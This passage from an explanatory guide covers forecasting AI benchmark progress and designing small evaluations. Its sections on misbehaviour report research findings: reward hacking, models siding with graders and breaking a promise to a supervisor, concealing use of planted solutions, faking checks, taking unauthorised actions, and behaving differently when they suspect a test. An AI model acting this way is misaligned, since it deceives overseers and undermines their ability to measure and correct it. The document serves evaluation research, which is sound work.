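| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts were close overall, and the one for FrontierMath was almost exact. But OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, which raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-bench score to 71.7%. According to figures in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, about two thirds of the participants made their predictions after the announcement. Most participants therefore had to predict a rise on FrontierMath from 24% to about 40%, which is much easier than predicting one from 2%.

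Participants' forecasts were least accurate on Cybench, where they predicted too little progress. Some didn't extend the existing trend, and many expected developers to avoid publishing high scores that might suggest their models were good at attacking computers. They predicted too much progress on SWE-bench Verified, partly because they knew that developers were competing for high scores on it. Staff of the AI Futures Project, who expected fast progress, did particularly well on Cybench, but one of them did worst on SWE-bench Verified because he predicted more progress than there was. So a general view of how fast AI will progress isn't enough to predict the result of an individual test. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate overall than people who expected it later.

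In log-odds, for comparison with the worked example, the score on Cybench rose 1.9 times as much as the median forecast implied, and the score on OSWorld 1.4 times as much. The score on SWE-bench Verified, measured from the o3 score, rose only half as much as forecast. Even when many people pool their judgment, the true change over a year can be about half or twice what they expect. The assumed slope of 5 also looks reasonable. At 0.55 units a year, it implies a rise of 2.75 in log-odds, which falls between the rises of 2.1 on both Cybench and OSWorld and the rise of 3.5 on FrontierMath from its original 2%.

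Most of the survey's participants came through the newsletter and social media of its organizer, the AI Digest, and half of them expected human-level AI by 2030. A more conventional group of experts has done worse. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collected forecasts from 339 people in industry, academia and policy. The median expert expected AI to reach 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 87% on a revised version of the same tiers, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The revision makes the comparison inexact, but AI had clearly passed the experts' forecast for 2030 within about a year.

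The same panel missed by a similar margin in a later round. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes predictions from late 2025 about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader commented on the article that this set had only 15 hard problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them. The jump was real but smaller than the percentages suggest, and forecasts of scores on any small test have the same problem.

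In April and May 2026 the panel predicted the longest task that a model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median expert expected 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. *Superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, expected 3.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey had closed. Anthropic had published that model's system card on 7 April. Much of the progress that the experts expected by December had therefore happened before the survey opened, but METR hadn't measured it yet. Evaluators can make the same mistake if they look for current weaknesses in a model that its developer has already surpassed.

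Even skilled forecasters seem prone to this. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey and now works at METR, published predictions for 2026 on 14 January. About a month later, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) that her software forecasts already seemed much too conservative. Around July, she revisited her other predictions in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). She had assumed that one of them, that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, had clearly failed, but she found the case more ambiguous, whereas it is easy to tell when a forecast of a score is wrong.

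Earlier forecasts also underestimated AI. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and experts in the field gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level by the deadline. Both groups also gave low probabilities to the scores that models went on to reach on three older benchmarks. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared forecasts on the tournament's 38 resolved questions with a rule that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat the rule. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not clearly beat the rule either. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving matters such as energy technology, where extending a trend works well, so the result may somewhat overstate the rule's accuracy.

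A good approach is to start with the trend, ask several colleagues to adjust it independently, and take the median. Judging by the few forecasts available from 2025 and 2026, the result will be too low more often than too high. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the shortage of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of the whole field. Almost all the available forecasts are for established benchmarks with results from many models. A new 50-task test with two or three results is harder to forecast, and nobody has published a comparable record for such tests.

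### The case against relying on forecasts

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations cannot reliably predict the specific capabilities of future models. Its main concern is a safety practice in which a developer tests for a less dangerous skill as a warning sign, expecting it to appear before the dangerous one. If the model lacks the less dangerous skill, the developer assumes it can safely build a somewhat stronger model.

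This works if the warning sign appears well before the dangerous skill. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways it can fail. The two may appear so close together that both emerge between one evaluation and the next. Or the dangerous skill may appear without any warning, for example because a single improvement produces both at once.

The common scale shows how little time there may be between a warning sign and the dangerous skill it precedes. If the dangerous skill is 0.2 units harder, frontier models improving at 0.55 units a year would take a little over four months to go from one to the other, which is about one model generation. At twice that pace it would take about two months, and a single new model could acquire both skills.

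A breakthrough doesn't require a new model. Barnett and Thiergart cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software vulnerabilities of one type. With a new harness, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. Under the assumptions of the worked example, the rise from 5% to 71% equals about 17 months of progress, which a forecast based only on the trend across models would have missed entirely.

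The record supports part of their argument. Year-ahead forecasts of well-known benchmarks have been useful, even after reasoning models arrived in late 2024 and scores rose above the trend. But an error of 20 points, as on Cybench, would be unacceptable if a developer were relying on the forecast to show that its next model could not help someone carry out an attack. The same error matters much less to an evaluator who would lose only three weeks' work on a new test.

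Lun Wang made a different argument in May 2026, that a qualitatively different model breaks tests in ways that are hard to notice. The test still produces a believable score but no longer measures what it used to, which is harder to spot than a model suddenly scoring 95%. Suppose an evaluator forecasts that the next model will solve 11 of the 50 tasks, and it does, but it found the answers to three of them in a file that earlier models never opened. The forecast looks perfect, but the score is wrong because the model properly solved only eight tasks.

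The surveys can't show how common this is, because they compare predictions with published scores, not with the underlying skills. It is still worth taking seriously, because reward hacking added slightly more than one doubling to METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.4, as much as the trend would add in four or five months. A score can also depend heavily on the harness, as GPT-6 Astra's did on ARC-AGI-3. The September 2024 check by Ho and colleagues is some evidence against the concern, since their scale still gave sensible results for reasoning models. But that scale averages over dozens of benchmarks, so one broken test would barely affect it, whereas a narrow evaluation has no other tests to offset an error.

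Forecasting each task as well as the total score helps an evaluator notice when the total is as expected but the pattern of successes is not. Before the new model arrives, the evaluator records the probability that it will solve each of the 50 tasks, based on the current model's partial successes and the demands of each task. These probabilities add up to the expected score, so a forecast of 11 might come from 15 fairly easy tasks at 60% and 35 hard ones at about 6%. If the model then solves 11 tasks but nine of them are hard, the total matches the forecast even though only about two hard tasks were expected to be solved. The model may have a new ability or may have found a shortcut, so those nine transcripts are the ones to read first.

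## Forecasting which misbehaviour will persist or grow

Unlike a capability, misbehaviour can easily weaken from one model to the next. To forecast it, an evaluator has to find out what causes it and how often it appears in older models, in very large samples and at different stages of training.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

At the start of the decade, larger language models beat smaller ones on most tests. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) described an exception in *TruthfulQA*. They wrote 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and finance, that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. Such a question might ask whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. People answered 94% of the questions truthfully, while the best model, from a group that included GPT-2 and GPT-3, answered 58% truthfully. The largest models were generally the least truthful.

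Lin and colleagues had expected this. A model trained to imitate text from the web also learns popular misconceptions, and a larger model imitates better. They concluded that changing the training objective would improve truthfulness more than making models bigger. Their forecast was therefore based on an explanation as well as a measured trend, and it applied only as long as developers relied on imitation.

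The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find more tasks on which models perform worse as they get larger. According to the organisers' paper, *Inverse Scaling* (2023), entrants submitted a set of text-completion examples, an argument for why the task mattered, and plots of how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed. The organisers offered up to ten prizes of $5,000, five of $20,000 and one of $100,000. They ran two rounds so that early entrants could improve their tasks after seeing results from other models and reading reviewers' comments.

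Several of the trends soon reversed. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports tests of larger models on eleven prize tasks. On six of them, performance first fell with model size and then rose. Adding one worked example to the prompt made all the remaining downward trends flat or U-shaped, and performance on many tasks improved steadily with size when models also wrote out their reasoning. However, someone had to write the examples by hand for each task.

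A failure rate can rise and then fall as models become more capable if a model needs some ability to be misled and more ability to see through the trick. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues model propensities with a product of two curves that has this shape. Suppose there are five models, each ten times larger than the one before, with the lower limit at the second model, the upper limit at the fourth, and a slope of 2. The failure rates are then 12%, 49%, 78%, 49% and 12%. An evaluator who had only the first three models, and extended the last step in log-odds, would forecast 93% for the fourth, which is 44 points too high even though all three measurements were accurate.

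Testing two or three model sizes isn't enough to tell whether a rising failure rate will last or later fall. The prize tasks suggest a simple check, adding one worked example to the prompt. If the failure disappears, the model probably misunderstood the task, and a stronger one may well understand it unaided. If tests show the model can identify the right answer but it still gives the wrong one, greater ability is less likely to help.

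Successive models can also differ in how long they reason, as well as in size. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which models become less accurate as they reason for longer. An evaluator can look for this pattern in a current model by running the same items at several reasoning settings. If misbehaviour increases with longer reasoning, a successor that reasons for longer by default may misbehave more.

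### Failures too rare for the test to show

Suppose a model fails on one prompt in 100,000. The chance that the failure appears at least once in 1,000 test prompts is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1000, or about 1%. An evaluator would need roughly 300,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In ten million uses, the failure should occur about 100 times.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information out of each prompt. Most tests record only whether a model misbehaved, but a prompt that the model refuses once may still succeed on one attempt in 500. Jones and colleagues estimate this chance, which they call the prompt's elicitation probability, and study how the highest values grow as they look at more prompts. Their method has four steps:

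1. Estimate the elicitation probability, p, of each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit the line ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to a much smaller share, such as one prompt in 100,000, and convert the score there back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums and other rare values. Under fairly general conditions, the far end of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which the line is approximately straight.

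Suppose the riskiest 1% of prompts have an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least 0.1%. Between the two, −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. The line implies that it falls by another quarter with every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts:

| Rarity of the prompt | −ln p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
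| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2.1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.91 | 5.4% |

A test of 1,000 prompts, none of which worked more than about once in 1,000 attempts, still leads to a forecast that one prompt in 100,000 will work about once in 50 attempts.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous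 than those that are too high because they give developers false confidence.

However, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so if 72% of forecasts were within one order, the rest must have missed by at least 3.5 orders on average. These large errors matter less than they seem to because most of the tests measured the chance that the model would produce one exact harmful sentence, which was usually tiny. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the most effective prompt would work on more than half of attempts.

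They also applied the method to multiple-choice questions in which a model could make misaligned choices, such as seeking power or resisting shutdown. They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that tell a model what role to play. Forecasts are most needed where no prompt in the small sample made the bad choice more likely than not. In those cases, the average error was 14 percentage points, only slightly better than the simpler method's 18.

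How much repeated sampling helps depends on how the failures are distributed. If every prompt has the same one-in-100,000 chance of failure, running 1,000 prompts 100 times each gives a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure. But if one prompt in 100,000 always fails and the others never do, repeated runs add nothing, and a sample that misses the failing prompt shows no sign of the problem even in its highest scores. Jones and colleagues' method works between these extremes, where somewhat risky prompts give some indication of how bad the rarest ones will be.

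Repeated sampling also takes a lot of compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the risk of each prompt more efficiently, then uses those estimates to forecast the risk of unseen prompts. If F is the share of prompts whose risk is no higher than a threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. If one prompt in 100,000 exceeds the threshold, that chance is about 10% for 10,000 new prompts and 63% for 100,000.

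These are forecasts of how the same model will behave when more people use it. Jones and colleagues assumed that later prompts would resemble the test prompts, but real attackers adapt. The researchers also checked their forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude. To forecast the next model's behaviour, an evaluator could apply the method to the last few releases and compare their estimated risks at one prompt in 100,000. This would be more informative than comparing test reports that each record zero failures.

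### Signs that appear during training

Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it. If a habit grows stronger from one checkpoint to the next, and the developer plans to use more of the same training, the next model will probably show more of it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a trend in OpenAI's o3 during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and an automated grader rewards the attempts that score well.

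Højmark and colleagues wanted to know whether the model had learned to do what its developer intends or whatever the grader rewards. The two are impossible to tell apart when the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so the researchers made two copies of each checkpoint and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double, while the other learned the reverse. If both copies write code in the style they associate with the grader, the model is following the grader. The researchers measured the difference between the copies in log-odds.

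They did not state these preferences in the prompt, because a capable model may take that for a test. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 did suspect a test and chose the users' style. They also checked the method on three models, each trained to please one of the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, though the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

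Across four checkpoints and 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users, leadership and a fictional European law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the differences changed little across checkpoints. This makes it less likely that the rise occurred only because later checkpoints absorbed the documents better. The rise was clear on two of the four main tests and weaker on the other two, and the researchers could not establish why.

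A test of honesty produced a more worrying result. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
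| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern. The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An evaluator whose test obviously rewards honesty could therefore see scores improve from one model to the next even as the models' honesty came to depend more on being graded. A forecast based on those scores would correctly predict results on the test but not how the model behaves elsewhere.

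Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase, because developers are using much more reinforcement learning and models are getting better at recognising their situation. Their evidence supports that direction, but it comes from one training run of an older model, before any safety training. The honesty comparison also covers only two checkpoints, so it has the same weakness as a trend from two model sizes. Models that others had trained to reward hack provide some further support. On one coding test, this training raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

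Evaluation awareness also tends to grow during training. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research described an experiment in which his team removed every training example that showed evaluation awareness, but it still rose over a short training run. He pointed to a similar rise that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5, and he expects the same for any developer that trains models with reinforcement learning.

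### Evaluation awareness in recent Claude models

Anthropic's audits of its 2026 models show an upward trend. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, collects the scores:

| Model | Share of audit transcripts scoring 6 or higher for evaluation awareness |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

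In these audits, AI investigators test a model in many invented situations. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used about 2,100 scenarios with two investigators each. To measure unstated awareness of being tested, another Claude-based investigator reads transcripts using a tool that translates the model's internal activity into text. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 2 to 5 means the evidence of awareness is weak or unconnected to anything the model did. A score of 6 or more means the translated activity links the awareness to a specific choice. The 43% therefore excludes cases where Mythos 5.2 suspected a test but apparently acted no differently.

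How confident we can be that the rise is real depends partly on the number of transcripts. With 400 per model, the increase from 36% to 43% would be barely distinguishable from chance. With 4,000, it would almost certainly not be due to chance, though the increase from 35% to 36% could still easily be. cheema also complains that Anthropic's wording and incomplete results make the prevalence unclear.

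The four models also belong to two product lines, so each line has two data points. Extending the Mythos line by another step of the same size in log-odds gives 51% for the next model, but the prize tasks are a reason not to trust such a short trend, and "higher than 40%" would be a safer forecast.

Trends in what models say can differ from trends in their internal activity. Anthropic reported in June that Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, with "only modest behavioral effects". In September it found that Mythos 5.1 mentioned being tested about as often as previous models. An evaluator who counted only these remarks would have missed part of the trend.

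cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the behaviour of Mythos 5.2, in either direction or size. A score of 6 means that awareness influenced a choice, but not whether the choice was better or worse. Anthropic had found examples of both in Mythos 5.1, mostly in an early version. In one long conversation, the model encouraged a dependent user to turn to friends and a therapist while its internal activity treated the exchange as a graded exercise. In other cases it concluded that its surroundings were fake and took an action that nobody had authorised.

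Without the missing information, we can't tell whether an audit makes a model look better or worse than it is. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of transcripts and awareness affects 43% of them. If it misbehaves in 0.5% of the affected transcripts, the rate in the rest must be about 3.1%, so the audit makes the model look better than it is. If it misbehaves in 4% of the affected transcripts, the rate in the rest is only about 0.5%. In the first case, a rise in awareness to 51% would lower the overall rate to 1.8% even if the model's behaviour had not improved.

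For the February 2026 system card of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness and reran its audits. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the finding that this modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour. Repeating the test for each new model would give evaluators a second trend to forecast, probably a more useful one.

Tests from outside Anthropic suggest that the effect can change abruptly. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 (the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2) took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt included a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The awareness score rose just eight points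 between the two versions, so it would have given little warning of this change. peralice calls the work tentative, and chose this one comparison because it had seemed the most telling in earlier tests.

The effect may also depend on the objective a model infers for a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six made the right decision less often in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct or incorrect objective moved its results substantially in opposite directions. This is compatible with peralice's result, since a line about measuring agent behaviour also hints at the objective. Still, evaluators can't assume that more awareness of being tested will make the next model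 look safer.

### Putting a number on the next model

Misbehaviour can also recede and come back. One of Anthropic's tests hides the solution to a coding task among the files and measures how often a model that uses it fails to tell the user. Mythos 5.1 failed to do so 70.1% of the time, less often than Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, but more often than three models released between them, although the sample was too small for the differences from those three to be significant. Mythos 5.1 was also the first model since Opus 4.7 with a clear tendency to grade work more leniently when told that Claude had produced it, though the bias was only 0.1 points out of 10. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, as a limitation of its risk assessment, that propensities may change suddenly with scale.

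A single expected rate is a poor forecast. Suppose a model falsely claims to have run a check in five of 50 situations. The evaluator might give a 30% chance that the developer's training will cut the rate to 2%, a 50% chance that it will stay at 10%, and a 20% chance that further training will raise it to 25%. The average is 10.6%, which suggests little change, even though the evaluator sees a 50% chance of a large change. Listing all three cases makes the forecast easier to check, because they correspond to about one, five and 12 false claims in 50 situations.

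Forecasters should base the probability of each outcome on evidence about the misbehaviour's cause. Growth is more likely if the developer's graders reward finished work and rarely check how the model did it. A system card that already describes the fault makes a targeted fix more likely. The same reasoning applies to less clear-cut conduct, such as aggressive tactics in Vending-Bench Arena, where models run competing businesses.

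If the count falls to one false claim, the model may have stopped faking checks, or it may have learned to recognise this kind of test. To prepare for this, the evaluator can write a second set of 50 situations that look like ordinary work and forecast the rate for each set separately. If the model fakes one check in the original set and six in the new one, the habit has probably survived.

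## Writing the test items and the grader

Once an evaluator has chosen a weakness they expect to last, they state what the score should show, write the items, try them on people, build a grader, check its decisions by hand and keep some items private. They also have to decide how many items they need and avoid making the test look harder than it is.

### The claim and the items

A good claim fits in one sentence and could turn out to be false. For the test of broken experiments, the claim might be "The model reports a fault in the set-up when the logs show that the fault caused the missing results." The logs must therefore contain the cause, and a model that blames the set-up of a sound experiment is wrong.

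It is unclear whether some well-known benchmarks measure what they are named for. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. BBQ-accuracy is meant to measure bias, but its rankings were closer to those of reasoning benchmarks than to those of other bias benchmarks. It is often the only bias benchmark in the release documents of recent commercial models, so a model could look less biased just because it reasons better. In some cases, benchmarks with the same answer format gave more similar rankings than benchmarks meant to measure the same concept.

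A new test has results from too few models for this kind of comparison, but control items can give similar information. The evaluator could write a second version of each broken experiment in which a note names the fault. If a model scores 30% on the normal version and 95% with the note, most of its failures come from not finding the fault. If it scores only 40% with the note, most of its failures have another cause, such as the length of the logs or an unclear question.

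Items also need to differ in more than their details. The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics* warns that a program can generate endless problems with little variety, because random numbers in a fixed template add only one kind of variation. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect with school mathematics problems. The standard deviation of the score between draws was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each.

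The standard correction divides the number of items by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items from each source and ρ measures how similar the results within a source are. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for the templates, using a small mathematics model. At that value, 50 items from 10 templates are equivalent to about 13 independent items. Results on software tasks from the same code repository were much less similar, and 40 tasks from two repositories were equivalent to about 26 tasks chosen at random. The broken experiments should therefore contain many kinds of fault rather than 20 versions of a low token limit.

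### People and graders

Testing the items on people shows whether anyone can solve them and gives the models' scores a point of comparison. SimpleBench, a set of 213 multiple-choice questions, has a human baseline of 84%. Epoch AI notes that the baseline comes from nine people who answered some of the questions. ARC-AGI-2's designers required that at least two people solve each task in under two attempts, according to a launch note quoted by Willison (2025).

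The two approaches can miss different problems. The average could be 84% even if a sixth of the questions were impossible to answer. The ARC rule catches impossible tasks, but a task could pass even if eight out of ten people failed it. An evaluator with a small test can avoid both problems by recording every person's result on every item. The people should also have the relevant skill, which for the broken experiments means having run similar ones.

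The grader, which decides whether an answer is correct, can be too strict or too lenient. Brandon Sayler quotes an audit of benchmarks for AI agents that found several lenient graders. One benchmark let agents list every possible answer, which inflated measured performance by 40%. WebArena used a language model as a judge without checking the judge's accuracy, which inflated measured performance by 1.4% to 5.2%.

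The importance of each kind of error depends on how good the model is. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. If p is the true share of correct answers, then

measured score = 0.90p + 0.05(1 − p).

A model that is right 10% of the time scores 13.5%, and a third of its answers marked correct are wrong. A model that is right 90% of the time scores 81.5%, and about half of its answers marked wrong are correct. A grader that worked well enough on weak models can therefore hide much of a stronger model's ability.

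The evaluator can estimate both error rates by grading some answers by hand, then solve the equation for p. Here, a measured score of 13.5% gives (0.135 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 10%. The next model may write its answers differently, which may change the error rates, so the evaluator should check the rates again.

### A re-grading of six physics benchmarks

By mid-2026, leading models still scored low on several physics benchmarks, although physicists who worked with them reported strong abilities. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had faculty members and graduate researchers investigate this discrepancy by deciding, in each case, whether the model had made a mistake, the grader had rejected a correct answer, or the benchmark had a defective question or answer key. They then repaired or removed the defective questions and retested the models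 with a different grading process.

These are the scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged over repeated attempts:

| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 | 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
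| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

The reviewers traced 308 apparent failures to a cause. They attributed 194 to the benchmarks, 95 to the graders and 19 to the model.

Some of the faults were simple. On PHYBench, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), and the grader gave it no credit because the answer key used the equivalent form √6P/18. HLE-Physics comes from *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,500 expert-written questions. One HLE-Physics question asks for the ratio of two non-negative quantities, but the key was −√2. A CritPt question didn't specify which of two common conventions to use, and they give energies that differ by a factor of four.

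The evidence is weaker for HLE-Physics than for some other benchmarks, because removing questions could account for the whole rise. A score of 47.3% on 202 questions is about 96 correct answers, which would be 82% of the remaining 116. The new score therefore depends on the reviewers being right that 86 questions (43%) were defective. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a separate check of 99 HLE physics questions, in which 16 had a wrong or unphysical key. That share is much lower, though Ansari and colleagues also counted ambiguous questions.

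For HLE-Physics and the first three benchmarks in the table, the reviewers looked only at questions that GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to have failed, so they would not have found wrong answers that the grader had accepted. This may also have favoured GPT-5.6 Sol over other models, because defective questions that it had passed stayed in. On HLE-Physics, GPT-5.6 Sol was almost level with Claude Fable 5 before the review and three points ahead afterwards. When two reviewers labelled the same question, they disagreed 28.6% of the time, and a third person had to decide.

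CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, gives the clearest evidence. Experts reviewed all 50 questions, repaired 29 and removed one. With the same grader, the score rose by 26 points, although adding missing assumptions may have made some questions easier.

CritPt's official answers are private, so the reviewers worked out their own. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 questions they reviewed, before any repairs. Even if it had failed the other 14, it would have scored 66% overall, about twice the published figure. Ansari and colleagues also cite a separate correction by Anthropic, on which Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.4%.

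*HLE-Verified* (2026) covers all subjects in Humanity's Last Exam and reports a smaller correction. Eight models gained 7 to 10 points on average, and 30 to 40 points on the items that had been faulty. An evaluator who had relied on the original physics scores would have greatly overestimated the headroom.

The failures that remained after the corrections are better starting points for new narrow tests. On one question, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly found the factors 48, 16 and 128 in all four attempts, but then added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the factors. On others, it overlooked a special case that the question allowed, or applied a valid result where its conditions did not hold.

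### Auditing the items and keeping some private

A 50-item test is small enough for someone to check every item. Reviewers should work out an approach before reading the key, as Ansari and colleagues asked their CritPt reviewers to do, because a plausible but wrong answer can mislead them. They also need to check answers that the grader accepted. Even if every answer in a sample of 20 accepted answers is correct, as many as 14% of all accepted answers could still be wrong.

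Language models can help find defects, but a person should check their repairs. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) describes an experiment in which models rewrote TruthfulQA items. The share of items with at least two detected flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but 56% to 68% of the revised items had new flaws.

The evaluator then randomly divides the items into a public set and a private one. A much higher score on the public set suggests that a model has seen those items or that its developer has trained for them. Phan and colleagues kept a private set for this purpose. But on a small test, the comparison detects only large effects. With 25 items in each set and a true score of 50%, chance alone could plausibly produce a gap of up to about 28 points.

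### How many items a test needs

For n independent items and a score of p, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

At a score of 10%, the standard error is about 4 points on 50 items and about 1 point on 1,000. If the next model solves 12 of the 50 items instead of five, the score rises by 14 points. The standard error of that difference is 7.4 points, so the rise is about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual significance threshold of 1.96.

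The usual error bar is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that it is often too narrow on tests with fewer than a few hundred items. At a score of 0% or 100% it has zero width, which wrongly implies certainty. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which extends from 0% to about 7% for a score of zero out of 50. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also cites a finding that typical evaluation software underestimates standard errors by 40% to 60%.

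The number of items needed depends on how large a change the evaluator expects. In the slower forecast for the 50-task test, the next model's score rises from 10% to 22%. Running each model once would detect that rise only about 38% of the time, and the evaluator would need about 140 items for an 80% chance of detecting it. In the faster forecast, the score rises to 41%, and 50 items would be enough to detect the rise about 97% of the time.

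#### Repeated attempts

Part of the uncertainty in an average score comes from the choice of items, and part from the model giving different answers to the same item. Repeated attempts reduce only the second part. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers a case where the model's chances of success on different items are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. With K attempts per item, the variance of the average score is (1 + 2/K)/3 of what it would be with one attempt. Four attempts halve the variance, so 50 items attempted four times each are as precise as 100 items attempted once. More attempts at the 50 items could never make them more precise than 150 items attempted once.

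Running each item several times instead of writing more items makes sense when items take a lot of work to write but little compute to run. In another of Miller's examples, 198 items can reliably detect a difference of 13.2 points with one attempt each and 7.5 points with ten. Under the same assumptions, 50 items can detect a difference of 26 points with one attempt each and 15 points with ten. Repetition helps less if the model almost always solves some items and almost never solves the rest.

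The evaluator also has to decide what to do with the repeated results. Their average shows how reliable the model is. Another common score, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* gives the formula for estimating it from c successes in n attempts:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. A model that solves an item twice in ten attempts has an average of 20% on it but a pass@4 of 67%. The average suits a claim about everyday work, while pass@k suits a dangerous capability that someone could keep trying to use.

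#### Paired comparisons

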